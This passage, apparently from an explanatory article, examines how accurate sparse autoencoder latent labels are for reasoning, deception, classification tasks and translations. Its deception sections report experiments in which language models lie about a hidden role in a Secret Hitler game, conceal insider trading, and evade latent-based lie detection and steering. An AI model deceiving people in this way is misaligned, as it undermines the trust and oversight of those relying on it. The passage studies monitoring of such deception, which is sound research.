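| 13118 | Handling things "separately" or "individually", step by step | Instructions for packing china | Working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
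| 1123 | "I first …", with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly" | Stocking an office break room | Subtracting 4 stickers from 7 |

Every top-activating example of latent 13118 in the reasoning dataset would be a piece of reasoning, because the dataset contains little else. A labeller who read only those examples could not learn that the latent also fires on advice about ironing shirts.

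### Why a cue word might win

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the model's internal vector for a reasoning text is

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is a direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The term g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and it is spread randomly over many directions. Assume that the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of these directions. If x is the size of the vector along one direction, the SAE's sparsity penalty, λ, shrinks the activation to

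max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

with the sign of x restored afterwards.

Suppose the cue has length 1, and the varied part also has a total length of about 1, spread over 100 directions, so it measures about 0.1 along each. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue's length shrinks to 0.7. A piece of the varied part survives only if it is more than three times its typical size, and in about three out of four texts, none of the 100 pieces is that large. If the same variation were spread over only four directions, about a third of its squared length would survive.

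The varied part disappears because it is hard to represent with a few active latents. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations have a similar problem, since they keep too few to represent 100 small pieces. This loss differs from absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one in some cases.

The argument depends on reasoning texts sharing nothing except the cue. If a language model had a single direction for "I am reasoning" that was present whatever the subject and wording, that direction would behave just like v and the SAE would keep it. So the mathematics shows why SAEs would miss reasoning that has no common direction, but doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. The researchers describe their mathematical model as simplified and use it to motivate their experiments.

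### Are the conditions too strict?

One could object that a determined search will break almost any label. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind and needed only three successes. Latents are often unreliable even under small changes to a text, as the "yellow shovel" sentences showed, so we should expect some paraphrases not to activate a latent, whatever it represents.

However, for 75% of the 153 latents covered by the paper's figures, the search needed no more than two rounds. That means at least three successes in ten attempts of each kind, so the counterexamples were not isolated cases. The other texts also had to activate the latent quite strongly. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent would probably pass such a test, because nearly all of its strong activations are on Arabic script, and a paraphrase in Arabic is still in Arabic script. Running the same search on a few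 latents like that would show how often it finds counterexamples to accurate labels.

A more serious objection concerns what counts as reasoning. Someone working out how to pack china, and in what order, is arguably reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also replace a person's deliberation with a statement of its result. In one example, a writer considers which areas of AI have seen the most progress, but the paraphrase only says that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A latent for deliberation should perhaps not activate on that paraphrase. Gemini wrote the texts and also made the final classification, so the same interpretation of reasoning affected both steps.

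There is strong evidence that these latents respond to how people and models write out a plan, but weaker evidence that they have no connection with reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a latent might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many latents. Their results are evidence against calling any one of these candidates "the reasoning latent".

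In a small steering experiment, the researchers amplified the top three candidates in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% respectively, and on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls the changes minimal, but some of these falls are large. The experiment doesn't settle whether the candidates are reasoning latents, because although amplifying them can disrupt the model's answers, pushing a real reasoning latent to twice its maximum might do that too.

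### Latents for deception

A latent that fired whenever a model lied would be useful for monitoring, and public SAEs contain many latents with "deception" in their labels. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents fire when a model lies.

One study adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. The model is given a transcript of earlier rounds and told that it is the secret Fascist Leader and wins if the other players elect it president. The other players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had only two trials.

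For Google's Gemma 2, the researchers looked at labelled latents from Gemma Scope:

| Latent | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | Silent in most cases |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | Silent in most cases |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | Silent in most cases |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | Silent in most cases |
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | Fired reliably |

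The four silent latents were also inactive in selected examples of a model concealing insider trading.

The researchers then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from the company Goodfire, in a version of the game where the factions were Snails and Slugs. They tried over 100 latents related to deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, even with such latents at their lowest setting, and turning them up didn't stop the lies either. Adjusting a latent for bananas in the same way could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool did work for at least some subjects.

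The comparison with bananas suggests an explanation. A label like "deception and betrayal" probably comes from passages about deception, such as a review of a spy novel or a news report on fraud. A model that says "I am a Liberal" is not writing about deception. An honest player could say the same sentence, and it is a lie only because of a role assigned much earlier in the prompt. A latent that fires on words such as "betrayed" could therefore be labeled accurately and still not fire on the lie.

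The same distinction between topic and act makes it hard to interpret latent 5665, which did fire. Its label, "secrecy in interactions", fits the whole game because every player has a secret role. To be useful as a lie detector, the latent would have to fire less when a player in the same game tells the truth. The rules also mention deception several times, so a latent for the topic could fire on the prompt whether or not the model goes on to lie. Separating the topic from the act requires comparing activations on the model's own speech between honest and dishonest players.

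The experiments are small. The table covers five latents in one model family, and the main text says the others were inactive in "most" examples without giving the number of transcripts. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and leave open whether the labels are wrong or whether lying depends on many latents at once.

Unlabelled activations were more useful in a second experiment, in which Llama models responded to 149 prompts about insider trading. The overall pattern of activations separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The pattern may therefore reflect the difference between placing an order and declining to, which a reader could already see in the output.

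### Lies of a different kind

In July 2026, Moustafa, Feser and Mai reported a larger test that didn't depend on labels, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes to recognise lies from the activity of Gemma-2-27B, one set using the model's internal vectors and the other using the 131,072 latents of an SAE. The training examples included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test sets contained other kinds of lies.

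These are the AUROC scores of the standard linear probes:

| What the model lies about | Internal vectors | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE latents and the original vectors performed about the same, and neither did well. A score of 0.31 is worse than guessing and means the probe tended to rate the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored 0.61 to 0.92 with SAE latents. These probes used the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive, so their task was somewhat different, but the latents evidently contain information about lies that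 a probe trained on other lies misses.

A single latent that fired on every kind of lie would have given the probes a reliable signal. The low scores make such a latent less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a probe may rely on other latents that happen to separate the training examples better. Moustafa and colleagues tested combinations of latents from one layer of one model, so their results provide little evidence about any particular label.

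### Latents chosen by a classification task

Labels can fail even for concepts that are easier to define than reasoning and deception. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text contains a particular phrase. They mainly found that probes using SAE latents were no better overall than ordinary probes. They also identified the single latent that did best on each task and asked GPT-4o to describe what activated it. The task was then an independent check on the description.

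Many of the labels fitted. The best latent for recognising basketball players, for instance, had a label about basketball teams and players. Others did not:

| Latent | GPT-4o's label, shortened | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50817 | names of researchers and scientific authors | Italy or another country | 0.989 |
| 100153 | professional roles, locations and organisations | The United Kingdom or another country | 0.978 |
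| 78823 | events, activities or items in particular places | Clickbait or not | 0.967 |
| 10555 | strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation | Headlines from Barack Obama's presidency or not | 0.782 |
| 105150 | statistical or numerical data | Text written by AI or by a person | 0.816 |
| 106376 | mathematical or programming notation | Short or long texts, and three news topics | 0.988 to 1.000 |

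Kantamneni and colleagues consider the first three labels wrong or imperfect. Latent 50817 fires on Italian concepts, which its label doesn't mention. Perhaps the Italian names in GPT-4o's examples belonged to scientists, and it labelled the wrong thing they had in common. Another labelling model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had described latent 78823 as about places and experiences, particularly in travel and tourism. Neither description mentions clickbait.

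However, a high score doesn't show which group activates a latent. The best latent for recognising male historical figures had a label about female individuals. It worked because a probe can treat the latent's inactivity as evidence that the person is a man. The clickbait latent could also be firing on the ordinary headlines, in which case its label about events in particular places might be reasonable. The evidence against the Italy label is stronger, because a latent that fired on every country except Italy would be very odd.

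### When the task is the wrong guide

The last three latents in the table did well for reasons unrelated to what the tasks were meant to measure. Latent 105150 fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation, but it seemed to recognise AI-written text because the probes read only the last token of each text. The AI texts in this dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones, which often ended in a space. Naming the latent "AI writing" after the task would have been no better than GPT-4o's label, "statistical or numerical data".

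Latent 106376 tracks text length. It scored perfectly at telling short texts from long ones and nearly perfectly on three news topics, presumably because the texts in those datasets differed in length. Its label describes mathematical and programming notation, which has no clear connection to text length or the news topics.

In another task, the latent that best recognised questions about causes had an AUROC of 0.947, and its label described questions that begin with "Why?". That label may be exactly right, in which case the task's name would overstate what the latent detects. The "reasoning" latents pose the same problem, because contrasting two sets of texts is also a classification task, and a latent can separate them by any difference in wording or format.

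The dataset used to test a label may also be wrong. Latent 369585 seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known dataset of sentences that people had judged acceptable or not. The researchers read the disputed sentences and found that many were clearly ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. A researcher who trusted the dataset would have underrated the latent, although finding the errors didn't require an SAE, since an ordinary probe revealed the same ones.

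The paper presents these latents as a selection of interesting cases, so they give no estimate of how many labels are wrong. They also don't show whether the errors came from the labeller's examples or from its interpretation of them.

### "Living room" in English and French

Latent 122774 is the clearest case of a label that fits some texts much better than others. Its label mentions rooms in a house, particularly living rooms and parlours. On English prompts, the latent separated texts containing the phrase "living room" from those without it with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64.

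They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and didn't fire at all on the French one. In a mostly English corpus, the top-activating examples would look the same whether the latent responded to the idea of a living room or just to the English words for it.

The failure also affected a method that relied on labels. To make a probe work better in French, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model the labels of eight latents and asked it to rank them by relevance to living rooms. It ranked latent 122774 first and latent 51330, whose label was about scientific experiments and laboratory equipment, last. But on the French prompts, latent 51330 scored 0.65, slightly higher than any of the others. The researchers suggest that either the labels need improving or the French test set has some quirk that this latent responds to.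 Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the probe's score by 0.024, far less than the change of language had lowered it.

### Three kinds of failure

These cases can be sorted by what the tests found, but the same result can fit in different rows depending on which concept the label is meant to name.

| Failure | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Poor specificity | The latent fires without the labelled concept | "Reasoning" candidates that fire on a few inserted tokens |
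| Poor sensitivity | The latent is silent on some texts that contain the concept | Latent 122774 on "living room" in French |
| Wrong concept | A different label fits the activations better | Latent 50817 (Italy), latent 105150 (punctuation), latent 13118 (doing things separately) |

The inserted tokens show only that a latent fires on text without reasoning. For latent 13118 and the others that Gemini tested, the researchers also found reasoning on which the latent did not fire. Judged by the label "reasoning", these latents have both poor specificity and poor sensitivity. But "doing things separately, step by step" explains why the china example activated the latent and the sum did not, so it is more likely that the label names the wrong concept. If no other label had explained both errors, the latent itself might not have represented a single clear concept.

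Latent 122774 could also be placed in another row. It is insensitive when used to detect mentions of living rooms across languages. Changing the label to "the English phrase 'living room'" would remove that fault but would not make the latent more useful for French texts.

The deception latents are the hardest to classify. Four of the five were insensitive as detectors of lying in this game. They may still work correctly as latents for text about deception, in which case the mistake would be expecting a topic label to describe the model's own behaviour. Latent 5665 might have poor specificity if it also fires on honest players. Deciding between these possibilities would require testing the latents on passages about deception written by an honest model, and on lies that never mention deception.
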